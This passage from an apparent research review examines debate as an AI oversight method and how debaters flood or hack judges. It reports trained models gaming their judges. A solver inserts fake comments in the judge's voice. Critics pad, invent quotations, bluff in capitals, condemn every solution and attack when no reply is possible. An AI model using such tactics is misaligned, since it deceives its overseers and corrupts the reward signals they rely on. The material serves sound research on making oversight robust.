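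The participants also told the model which evidence had convinced them, so it could respond to that evidence. An honest debater facing 20 claims usually doesn't get this guidance. It may use a fifth of its words on a claim the judge has already dismissed and leave the one the judge believes unanswered.

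## Whether sheer volume sways the judge

How much an unanswered claim hurts the honest debater depends on whether the judge weighs claims by how much each supports the conclusion or just counts them and favours the side with more. Suppose the honest debater has three good reasons, each of which triples the odds that its answer is right, and the opponent has 20 poor ones. A judge who counts would favour the opponent, 20 to 3. If the judge instead weighs the claims, starting from even odds, the good reasons raise the odds to 27 to 1 in the honest debater's favour. If each poor claim deserves to shift the odds by only 5%, all 20 together cut them by a factor of about 2.7, to about 10 to 1.

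However, weighing fails if the judge slightly overrates poor claims. If each of the 20 claims raises the dishonest debater's odds by 20% instead of 5%, together they multiply those odds by 38, which puts the dishonest debater ahead. A large number of claims can therefore persuade a judge who considers each one separately and makes the same small mistake every time.

### Nine arguments or three

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo compared messages containing nine arguments with messages containing three. They also varied the quality of the arguments and how much the issue mattered to people personally. According to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), people who seemed to be judging by rule of thumb agreed more with the nine arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and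 Number of Arguments* similarly summarizes the earlier research as showing that more arguments seemed to work better on people to whom the issue mattered little, while the effect on people to whom it mattered more depended on how good the arguments were.

Petty and Cacioppo propose two routes to persuasion. On the central route, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) describes it, people examine the arguments and accept or reject the claim accordingly. On the peripheral route, they respond to other features of the message, such as its length. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman gave students strong or weak arguments against views the students held, and found that the quality of the arguments determined whether the students were persuaded when the issue was personally relevant.

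Other experiments fit the theory less well. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. The number of arguments affected only the readers who expected to discuss the topic at a later session. The others responded to likeability. Perhaps careful readers gave six good arguments more weight than two, as they should, while less careful readers used whichever cue stood out. The experiment in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three, and made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments were moderately good, and their number had no significant effect overall.

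A debate judge doesn't clearly belong to either group, because the judge has a reason to pay attention, especially if correct verdicts earn a bonus, but may know too little to tell a good argument from a bad one. Under the theory, people need both motivation and ability to examine arguments, so a conscientious judge who can't follow the physics may still go by the number of arguments. These experiments also used a single message, with no opponent to point out which of the nine arguments were weak.

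### The detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges who read arguments from both sides. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had found most suspicious. Each side first laid out the facts that suited it, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other side's. The debaters could interpret the facts as they liked but could not invent any. The judges read the debates but not the stories.

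The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four manipulations. They applied each manipulation to the side accusing the culprit and to the side accusing the innocent suspect, and made two versions of each. With one unaltered debate per story, this gave

4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side that accused the culprit. The table shows how far each manipulation moved them towards the side that used it.

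| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact or interpretation | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Used a common fallacy, such as a false dilemma | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a supporting reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
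| All four pooled | | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is unlikely to be chance (p = .002), but none of the four effects is established on its own. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but its interval includes zero, and the study found no evidence that the manipulations differed in strength. Only 72 people judged a verbose debate, and an experiment would need roughly twice as many judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 11.1 points.

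The shift is half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when that side used a manipulation (66.9%) and when its opponent did (49.7%). In the unaltered debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so on the raw figures the manipulations helped only the second speaker. That pattern may be due to chance, because the unaltered debates had only 72 judges.

### What the extra reason did

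Verbosity is the manipulation closest to flooding, because the longer side made more points instead of just using more words. It added one reason to its accusation and another to its rebuttal, each with supporting facts. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The model defending the wrong answer accused Colonel Barrow, who had visited a restroom with a view of the necklace. The verbose version added that his baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. One judge sided with this accusation because it "highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". The judge knew that marks in the carpet pointed to a guest in high heels, but found the pockets more convincing.

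This judge was comparing two pieces of evidence rather than counting them. The example fits one explanation for Hackenburg and colleagues' results, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener. A second relevant reason should also sway a sensible judge somewhat. If it doubled the odds, an undecided judge would move from 50% to 67%, more than the 11.1-point change in the study. The verbosity result could therefore come from reasonable people responding to evidence that one side had selected for them.

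Liu and colleagues added reasons to one side's case but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to answer them. The added reasons were in effect dropped arguments, and an honest debater who could reply to them might have weakened their influence on the judge.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a long speech that hadn't been selected this way might have less effect. But a debater trained against a judge would also learn to keep the tactics that work on it. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors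 instead of by being right.

### Judges who could barely tell who was right

The published figures imply that about 52% of all verdicts were correct, and about 51% of those on the unaltered debates, compared with 50% for random guessing. The debater accusing the culprit therefore had almost no advantage that a manipulation could remove. One reason may be that debaters were banned from inventing facts, so their opponents had no outright lies to expose. The study shows how presentation affects judges who can hardly tell which side is right. Volume may matter less when a refutation can settle the question.

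Speaking order seemed to matter more than any manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. But each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories. Accuracy ranged from 72% in a story about a missing quarterback, where the culprit's accuser spoke first, to 29% in one about a missing briefcase, where it spoke second. People who had read the full stories online found the second pair no harder than the first, which supports a real order effect, but four stories are too few to rule out other differences between the debates.

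After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the manipulated side. Those 88 had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

Noticing a manipulation may help people resist it, but given the order of the questions, people may instead have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case. The 88 were also no better at finding the culprit, with 52% correct against 51%. Half of the manipulations supported the true answer, so a judge who marks speakers down for using a trick will sometimes mark down the one who is right.

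Verbosity was the easiest manipulation to recognise, yet only 15 of the 72 people who saw it identified both the technique and the side using it. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the relevant bias reliably protected people. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

Relying on physical evidence was more strongly linked to accuracy. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. Most of that difference came from the necklace story, where marks in the carpet were the important clue. In that story, 85% of those who used physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In the quarterback story, judges who used physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. A general instruction to look for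 physical evidence would therefore help only in some cases.

### AI judges and padded answers

A developer who trains debaters on many thousands of debates will probably use an AI judge for most of them. Tests of AI judges usually measure verbosity bias by padding answers with text that makes them longer but no better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang added the same harmless filler to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for several larger models from MiniMax.

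This is a difference between weak and strong judges, not a fall over time, and it comes from one dataset and one piece of filler. Even on the original pairs, Qwen3-1.7B picked the better answer only 46.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Taking a majority vote among five of its verdicts raised that only to 48.2%, because it tended to make the same mistakes each time. A developer can't expect to remove a judge's errors by asking it repeatedly.

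Newer judges may have the opposite bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff used 500 questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded the clearer answer in one test and the less clear answer in another, and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, favored padded answers, but five models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized them. When the clearer answer was padded, each of the five changed its verdict in at least 5 more cases per 100 than chance would explain.

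Some of this may be good judgment, since padding can obscure a clear answer. But a judge that dislikes length could also hurt the honest side of a debate, whose refutations tend to be longer than the claims they answer. A dishonest debater could then gain by making a few short false claims that take its opponent long explanations to refute.

Padding is also very different from a large number of false claims. It gives the judge no new reason to accept the answer, so the judge can ignore it without checking anything. A false claim looks like a reason until someone checks it, so a model that skips padding might still give credit for all 20 claims in a Gish gallop, especially if it summarises the speeches instead of checking the claims.

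Liu and colleagues used six AI models to select their debates. Each model judged eight verbose debates in which the longer side was the one it had rejected in the unaltered version. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict in seven of the eight and GPT-5.4 in six, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. These rates are higher than they would be for typical debates, because the researchers discarded any debate in which no model changed its verdict. They also come from only four stories. Still, they show that one or two added reasons can change a fairly recent judge's verdict, even if its successors penalize filler.

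### Short debates with human and AI judges

Judges did better in a set of short debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit the researchers chose to keep human judges' attention. Both copies wrote each turn at the same time, so neither could see the other's latest argument before writing its own. The judges picked one of two statements before the debate and again after it.

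About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). In the consultancy condition, where judges could ask questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In another of these experiments, the accuracy of groups whose members' votes carried different weights rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

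The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Both models started with far higher accuracy than the human judges, so debate had less room to improve it and more room to lower it.

Carro and colleagues also found that people who were very confident after the debate were more likely to be right, but in the detective debates, highly confident judges were wrong more often than not. The results may differ because a debater with the true answer about supersonic aircraft can draw on outside facts, while the detective debaters had to work from the same few clues. A developer would need to test whether confidence predicts accuracy on the questions at hand before using it to decide which verdicts to trust.

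The study shows that people can learn from a debate that limits each side to 300 words. It can't show how much the word limit contributed, because the researchers did not vary length. They also did not tell the debaters to flood the judge with claims. Each side had room for the 20 false claims in the earlier illustration, but a debater trying to make a coherent case has little reason to write that way.

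### A missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run a debate experiment that varies the number of claims directly. Liu and colleagues came closest, but their verbose speeches differed from the originals in length as well as in the number of points.

An experiment on flooding could give both debaters the same word limit and a question with a known answer, then have the dishonest side make 2, 5 or 20 claims. The honest side would see those claims and choose which to refute. The judge would pick a winner and also rate each claim separately. If judges disbelieved every claim but still favoured the side that made 20, the number of claims would be swaying them. If they instead found each false claim slightly credible, they would be judging the content of the claims, but their small errors would add up in the dishonest side's favour.

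The experimenters would also need to include true claims. A rule or warning that makes judges ignore long lists would defeat a Gish gallop, but it would also defeat an honest debater who has 20 good pieces of evidence.

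## Flooding learned in training, and word limits against it

Liu and colleagues deliberately lengthened speeches in their detective debates, but debaters trained to win can learn to write longer speeches without being asked. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward is a judge's vote and the judge prefers longer texts, the model will learn to write at length, whether or not the added text is true.

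In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind saw the debater acting as critic learn to write at length during training.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The debates were about mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes on whether Alice's answer is correct. It votes eight times for each debate, and Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins. If she wins six, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

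A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. In either role it could reason privately before writing. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, and Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers wanted a judge weaker than the debaters because developers may use an older model to supervise the training of a more capable new one. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

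They compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge voted on her solution without hearing from a critic, which amounts to consultancy with training. In the other, she earned a reward for each correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on how well training on the judge's votes could work.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began writing comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't there, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions contained them. One problem asks in how many orders a secretary could type the letters that remain after lunch. Alice wrongly assumed that the last letter of the day would be the first one typed in the afternoon, so she answered 128 instead of 704. She then wrote that Bob could find no flaws in her solution and that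 the judge would find it easy to follow. These comments were only padding, but the judge accepted the solution. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

### Critics without a word limit

In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues let Bob write critiques of any length. The critiques grew much longer, and Bob soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that accuracy collapsed. A collapse would be expected if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, because a correct solution then gets no more reward than a wrong one and she has nothing to learn from.

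The researchers don't say whether the long critiques raised many separate objections or padded out a few, and they give no examples from these early runs or figures for the critiques' length. The difference matters because a judge can skip padding but has to check each separate objection. The experiments show that a critic can learn to win by writing more, but they don't show that it learned the Gish gallop.

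Here the flood came from the attacking side, like the thirty objections to a good program in the earlier example. Suppose that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of false objections, independently of one another, and rejects a solution if it accepts any objection to it. A single false objection then defeats a correct solution 5% of the time, and thirty defeat it

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

of the time. Bob also writes after seeing Alice's solution, so he can choose his objections to suit it. In the basic version of the game she cannot reply, and has to write a solution that will survive whatever he decides to say.

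The judge also has to do a lot of work to reject a bad objection. In one of the published debates, Alice correctly found the two values of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. Bob wrote about 80 words accusing her of misusing the condition for such a sequence. The judge wrote well over 1,000 words before deciding that he was wrong. Part of that was a check of Alice's own working, but the judge also quoted and answered Bob's critique almost sentence by sentence.

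### Limits of 50 to 150 words

Kenton and colleagues stopped the flood by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They stated the limit in Bob's instructions and reduced his reward in proportion to the number of words over it. If Alice's share of the votes is r, the limit is L and Bob writes w words, where w is more than L, his reward is

1 − r − λ(w − L),

where λ is the price of each extra word. One of the eight votes is worth 0.125. If λ were 0.005, for example, 25 extra words would cost as much as one vote. Bob would still gain by exceeding the limit if those words won him two votes, so the developer has to set the price high enough.

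A word limit also reduces the number of objections Bob can raise. At 15 words each, thirty objections take 450 words. A limit of 150 words leaves room for ten, which would defeat a correct solution 40% of the time under the earlier assumptions. A limit of 50 words leaves room for only three and would reduce that rate to 14%.

The word limit did not apply to Alice's solution or to Bob's private reasoning. Bob could therefore search for an error for as long as he liked, and the limit restricted only how many words he could use to explain it.

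The table gives the highest accuracy Alice reached on problems held back from training.

| What Alice's reward depended on | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in accuracy between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. Alice's accuracy stayed near its highest level with the critic but fell without it. This matters because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

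The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. This is better than using the share of correct verdicts, because a judge that rejected every solution would get a high share right whenever most solutions were wrong.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say such figures are overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep training stable, and used only about half of each batch to train Alice. Slower learning could itself have delayed when she began to fool the judge, so the critic may explain only part of the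 stability.

The evidence for the word limit is even less precise. The three limits gave similar accuracy, but the researchers ran each only once or so and report no results for limits above 150 words. The claim that Bob needs a limit at all is based on the early experiments, and the researchers describe the outcome of those without giving measurements.

### How the critic used its words

Some of Bob's short critiques were very good. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of a product. She correctly worked out that a certain sum could not go below about 3.62, but then assumed it could equal that number. Bob explained in about 70 words that it couldn't, and the judge ruled against her. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this kind of refutation.

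Bob also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won him a vote or two but seldom a majority. At the 150-word limit he became more aggressive and used more bold text. He occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held steady.

His instructions did not call for any of this. In most runs they described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and otherwise point out a single error that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, because conceding gave Alice the votes. He behaved the same way when instructed to present the strongest case against her. An instruction not to flood the judge would probably also have failed if flooding had still won votes.

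The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she obeyed at first, but after training her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

### An extra round for a weaker judge

The researchers then made the judge much weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself, so it had to rely more on the debate.

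Bob bluffed in response, making up quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. The word limit didn't prevent them, since a made-up quotation fits into 50 words.

Letting Alice reply helped with the weaker judge. Verdicts were most reliable when she had a rebuttal, less reliable when Bob had the last word, and least reliable without a critic. With the rebuttal, her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been under the normal judge without a rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

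In one of these debates, Bob asked the judge to look carefully at Alice's analysis of a function but did not say what was wrong with it. Alice explained the analysis again in about the same number of words, and the judge sided with her. Such a vague objection takes little effort to make, but Alice had only one thing to defend. Several specific objections would have been harder to answer within the same word limit.

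Alice's rebuttals also fell short of honest argument, because she learned to use capitals and to accuse Bob of misconduct. The researchers call the improvement in the judge's verdicts tentative good news about extra rounds, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

### What short critiques leave out

The researchers see the word limit as a stopgap because it also restricts honest critics. Some errors are too subtle to explain in 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit may keep Bob from making some substantive criticisms, and the judge would then miss flaws that Bob had found.

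Another experiment suggests that a model can recognize a wrong solution and still be poor at convincing a judge that it is wrong. The researchers trained Bob with access to the correct answers while Alice stayed fixed. When his reward depended on saying correctly whether her solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well, but when it depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or too inconsistently for Bob to learn what persuaded it.

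The scoring rule made the task harder because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a faulty argument can still lead to a correct answer. If Bob exposed a real mistake, the judge might still have to solve the problem from scratch to find out whether it changed the answer. In the original theory of debate, the judge only needs to check the disputed step.

How much Bob's conduct matters depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues for every client, guilty or innocent, and accept that he may lie as long as Alice learns to give correct answers. But if the debate is meant to settle a particular question, a critic that wins with false objections directly defeats its purpose.

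### Critics that win by overstatement

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a critic misled the judge but training didn't collapse. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems. The judge was either Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or another copy of the Qwen model.

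The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof. The researchers call this the spurious-critique strategy. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned what they call the back-stab strategy, in which it agreed with the solution in its first critique and then denounced it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

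Both judges rejected more correct solutions as training continued. Rejections rose sharply with the weaker judge after the first 50 training steps, and more slowly and by less with the stronger one. The share of solutions that were correct still kept rising. With the weaker judge, debate training ended with a higher share than consultancy but a lower share than training on the correct answers.

This is possible because a solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose the critic's tactics lead the judge to accept only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still five times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the solver has an incentive to answer correctly. That incentive disappears only when the judge rejects everything, which is probably close to what happened in DeepMind's early runs.

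Wells and colleagues caution against reading much into the accuracy result, because their plots come from a single random seed and they put more effort into improving the instructions for debate than those for consultancy. They are more confident about the critic's behaviour, which they attribute to two rules. The critic is rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, even when it is right, and it has the last word. They suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising critiques that the solver shows to be spurious, but they don't know whether these changes would keep working or whether the critic would find subtler ways to cheat.

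These critics seem to have relied more on repetition and tone than on many separate objections. Repeating a complaint takes even less effort than inventing a new one, but a judge that checked the mathematics would have had little reason to give the repetition any weight.

### Selecting drafts instead of training

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N selection as a substitute for reinforcement learning because it takes less compute. A model writes N drafts and the researchers keep the one that does best with the judge, without changing the model itself. The debaters were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the judges were weaker models, and the tasks involved programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

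Selection made the debaters' answers more accurate. In some settings it also began to favour answers that exploited the judge's errors, but more rounds of debate reduced the problem, much as the extra rebuttal did for Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge. Selecting the critic's drafts as well as the solver's made no measurable difference to how well the solver did.

Kenton and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their early experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic at all, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The two results may be compatible, because selecting drafts puts much less pressure on the debaters than training does. A solver has more opportunity to learn what a fixed critic misses when it changes over a long training run than when it only chooses among its usual drafts.

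Selection can also miss a flooding strategy because, as Wells and colleagues point out, it only finds behaviour that the original model already shows reasonably often. If one draft in 10,000 used a trick, a set of 100 drafts would include it about 1% of the time. But reinforcement learning can make a rare habit a little more common at each step until it appears in almost every response. A developer who tested a debate format only by selecting drafts could therefore conclude that its critics behave well and then see them flood the judge during training.

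### Why the outcomes differ

Earlier attempts to train debaters gave both sides the same kind of task. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about short stories, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. An earlier project, described in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not produced a significant improvement.

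The format of the story debates made some of the tricks that later critics learned harder to use. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long and the judge had not read them, but the debaters could support their claims with certified quotations. A debater could still quote selectively, but could not pass off an invented quotation as certified, as Bob tried to do with the weaker judge. Both debaters also had to defend an answer, whereas in the mathematics debates Bob only had to attack, so any tactic that made the judge more suspicious helped him.

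Arnesen and colleagues expected training to help as long as models improve at refuting arguments as fast as they improve at making them. Gould and colleagues fear that this condition will fail on questions that are hard to check, and that models will learn to be convincing before they learn to be right. Competition mathematics is a fairly easy test because every problem has a definite answer that a capable judge can often work out.

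Kenton and colleagues think that Wells and colleagues also started from a model that had too little left to learn. It could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so Wells and colleagues had to hold it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the DeepMind experiments, both the solver and the critic had room to improve at mathematics, so the critic could gain from getting better at finding real errors as well as from better rhetoric.

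The quality of the judge probably matters at least as much. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even in their successful runs, Bob used capitals and spoke of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, much as Wells and colleagues' critics did. DeepMind's normal judge usually worked through the mathematics anyway. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning, Bob's bluffs began to succeed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reached a similar conclusion without training any debaters. They found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them.

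In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems, using the verdicts of judges of different sizes and no critic. The better a judge was at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones at the start, the smaller the share of wrong answers it came to accept. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with one of the weakest judges, which came to accept practically all of its answers, but stayed at 33% with the strongest. Wang questions Kenton and colleagues' view that the gap in ability between the model and its judge drives the problem. He suspects that the judge's own ability matters more, but says that his 12 combinations of model and judge are too few to separate the two explanations.

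The wrong answers that fooled Wang's judges were often short and fluent. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. In the one case where the judge was smaller than the model, the answers that fooled it averaged 186 tokens and the others averaged 183. Answers could not exceed 256 tokens, so the model had little room to win by writing more, but it still learned to mislead the judge.

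## Limits on turns and claims, and penalties for refuted claims

A debater with a word limit can still spread its words over many subjects. To counter the Gish gallop, Scott proposed limiting the subjects too. In her format, the two sides first agree on a narrow topic, such as intermediate fossils or whether evolution breaks the second law of thermodynamics. The creationist speaks about it for 10 minutes, the scientist has 5 minutes for a rebuttal, and the creationist has 2 minutes to reply. They then reverse roles, and the scientist opens on an agreed topic under the same time limits.

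Shortening the speeches does not by itself help the scientist. At 150 words a minute, the creationist has time for 100 false claims of 15 words each, and the scientist has time to refute 12 of them, about an eighth, at 60 words each. If both had spoken for 45 minutes, the scientist could have refuted a quarter of the claims, because the speeches would have been equally long.

The narrow topic makes the difference. A hundred claims about intermediate fossils will mostly repeat a few mistakes, such as the idea that an intermediate fossil must be the direct ancestor of a living species. If each refutation answers eight claims, 12 refutations answer 96 of the 100. The scientist can look up the answers beforehand, because a creationist who brings up polonium halos is off topic. The audience also hears the first answer after 10 minutes instead of 45 or 60, while it still remembers the claims. The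 format therefore partly protects the opponent's room to reply, the opponent's search for errors and the judge's attention, whereas most other rules protect only one or two of these.

Its weak point is the 2-minute reply, whose 300 words have room for 20 new claims that the scientist gets no chance to answer. A rule that the reply may only address the rebuttal would prevent this.

Scott reported that the Institute for Creation Research, Gish's organisation, refused to debate whenever someone offered it this format, and she took the refusals as a sign that the format would work. The refusals are weak evidence, because the organisation may have preferred long speeches for other reasons, such as the crowds they drew, and a format that one side always declines never gets tested. An AI developer can impose the format on both debaters, but somebody still has to choose the topics. If the question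 is whether a large program is safe to run, a dishonest debater will push for the topics on which its case looks strongest.

### Limits in experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments on debate with written arguments limited almost everything. Most used questions about science fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters had read the story, and the judge had little or no access to it.

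In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write one argument for each of two answers. Judges were most accurate when they saw the excerpts the writers had chosen but not the arguments. The researchers suspected that debate needs counter-arguments, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they had other writers reply to each side's case. Under the ordinary payment rules, judges who read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who read only the excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant.

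Two later projects had better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from a university debate team, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and accuracy was 88% with human judges and 76% with AI judges. In both, the judges could not read the story at all.

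| Experiment | Debater's limit | Rounds | Judge's limit | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 500 characters, plus one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters | 1 | 90 seconds | Judging time, in pilots |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | One argument and one reply per side | 2 | 5 minutes per decision | One round or two |
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation | As many as the judge wanted | A small charge for each extra round | Length, informally, in pilots |
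| Khan and colleagues | 150 words | 3 | None | Length and number of rounds |

Only Khan and colleagues tested length in a formal experiment. They told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, matched them against each other and rated them by their wins, as in chess. Debaters who wrote longer arguments got higher ratings, because the AI judge (GPT-4 Turbo) favored longer arguments even when the shorter one was more truthful. This is a good reason to give both sides the same limit, but it doesn't show what that limit should be. The researchers didn't report the judge's accuracy when both sides wrote 100 words and when both wrote 300.

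Michael and colleagues chose a 750-character limit because their debaters didn't always fill longer turns and sometimes couldn't fit a complete argument into shorter ones. In the one-turn experiment, judges were about equally accurate whether they had 60, 90 or 120 seconds. So none of the four projects shows how tight a limit has to be to stop a debater from flooding the judge with claims, and no debater in them tried to do this.

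Limits on the kind of claim may matter more than limits on length. In Khan and colleagues' study, debaters could mark a passage as a quotation, and a program checked it against the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The honest debater therefore didn't have to find made-up quotations. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate, since the dishonest side could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The labels didn't always work, because the AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite an instruction to trust only verified ones.

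### Letting the judge end the debate

Michael and colleagues limited rounds with a price instead of a fixed number. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Going from 50% to certainty is worth 1 point, which is also the cost of 20 extra rounds. A judge who is already 90% sure should continue if another round is likely to add about two percentage points.

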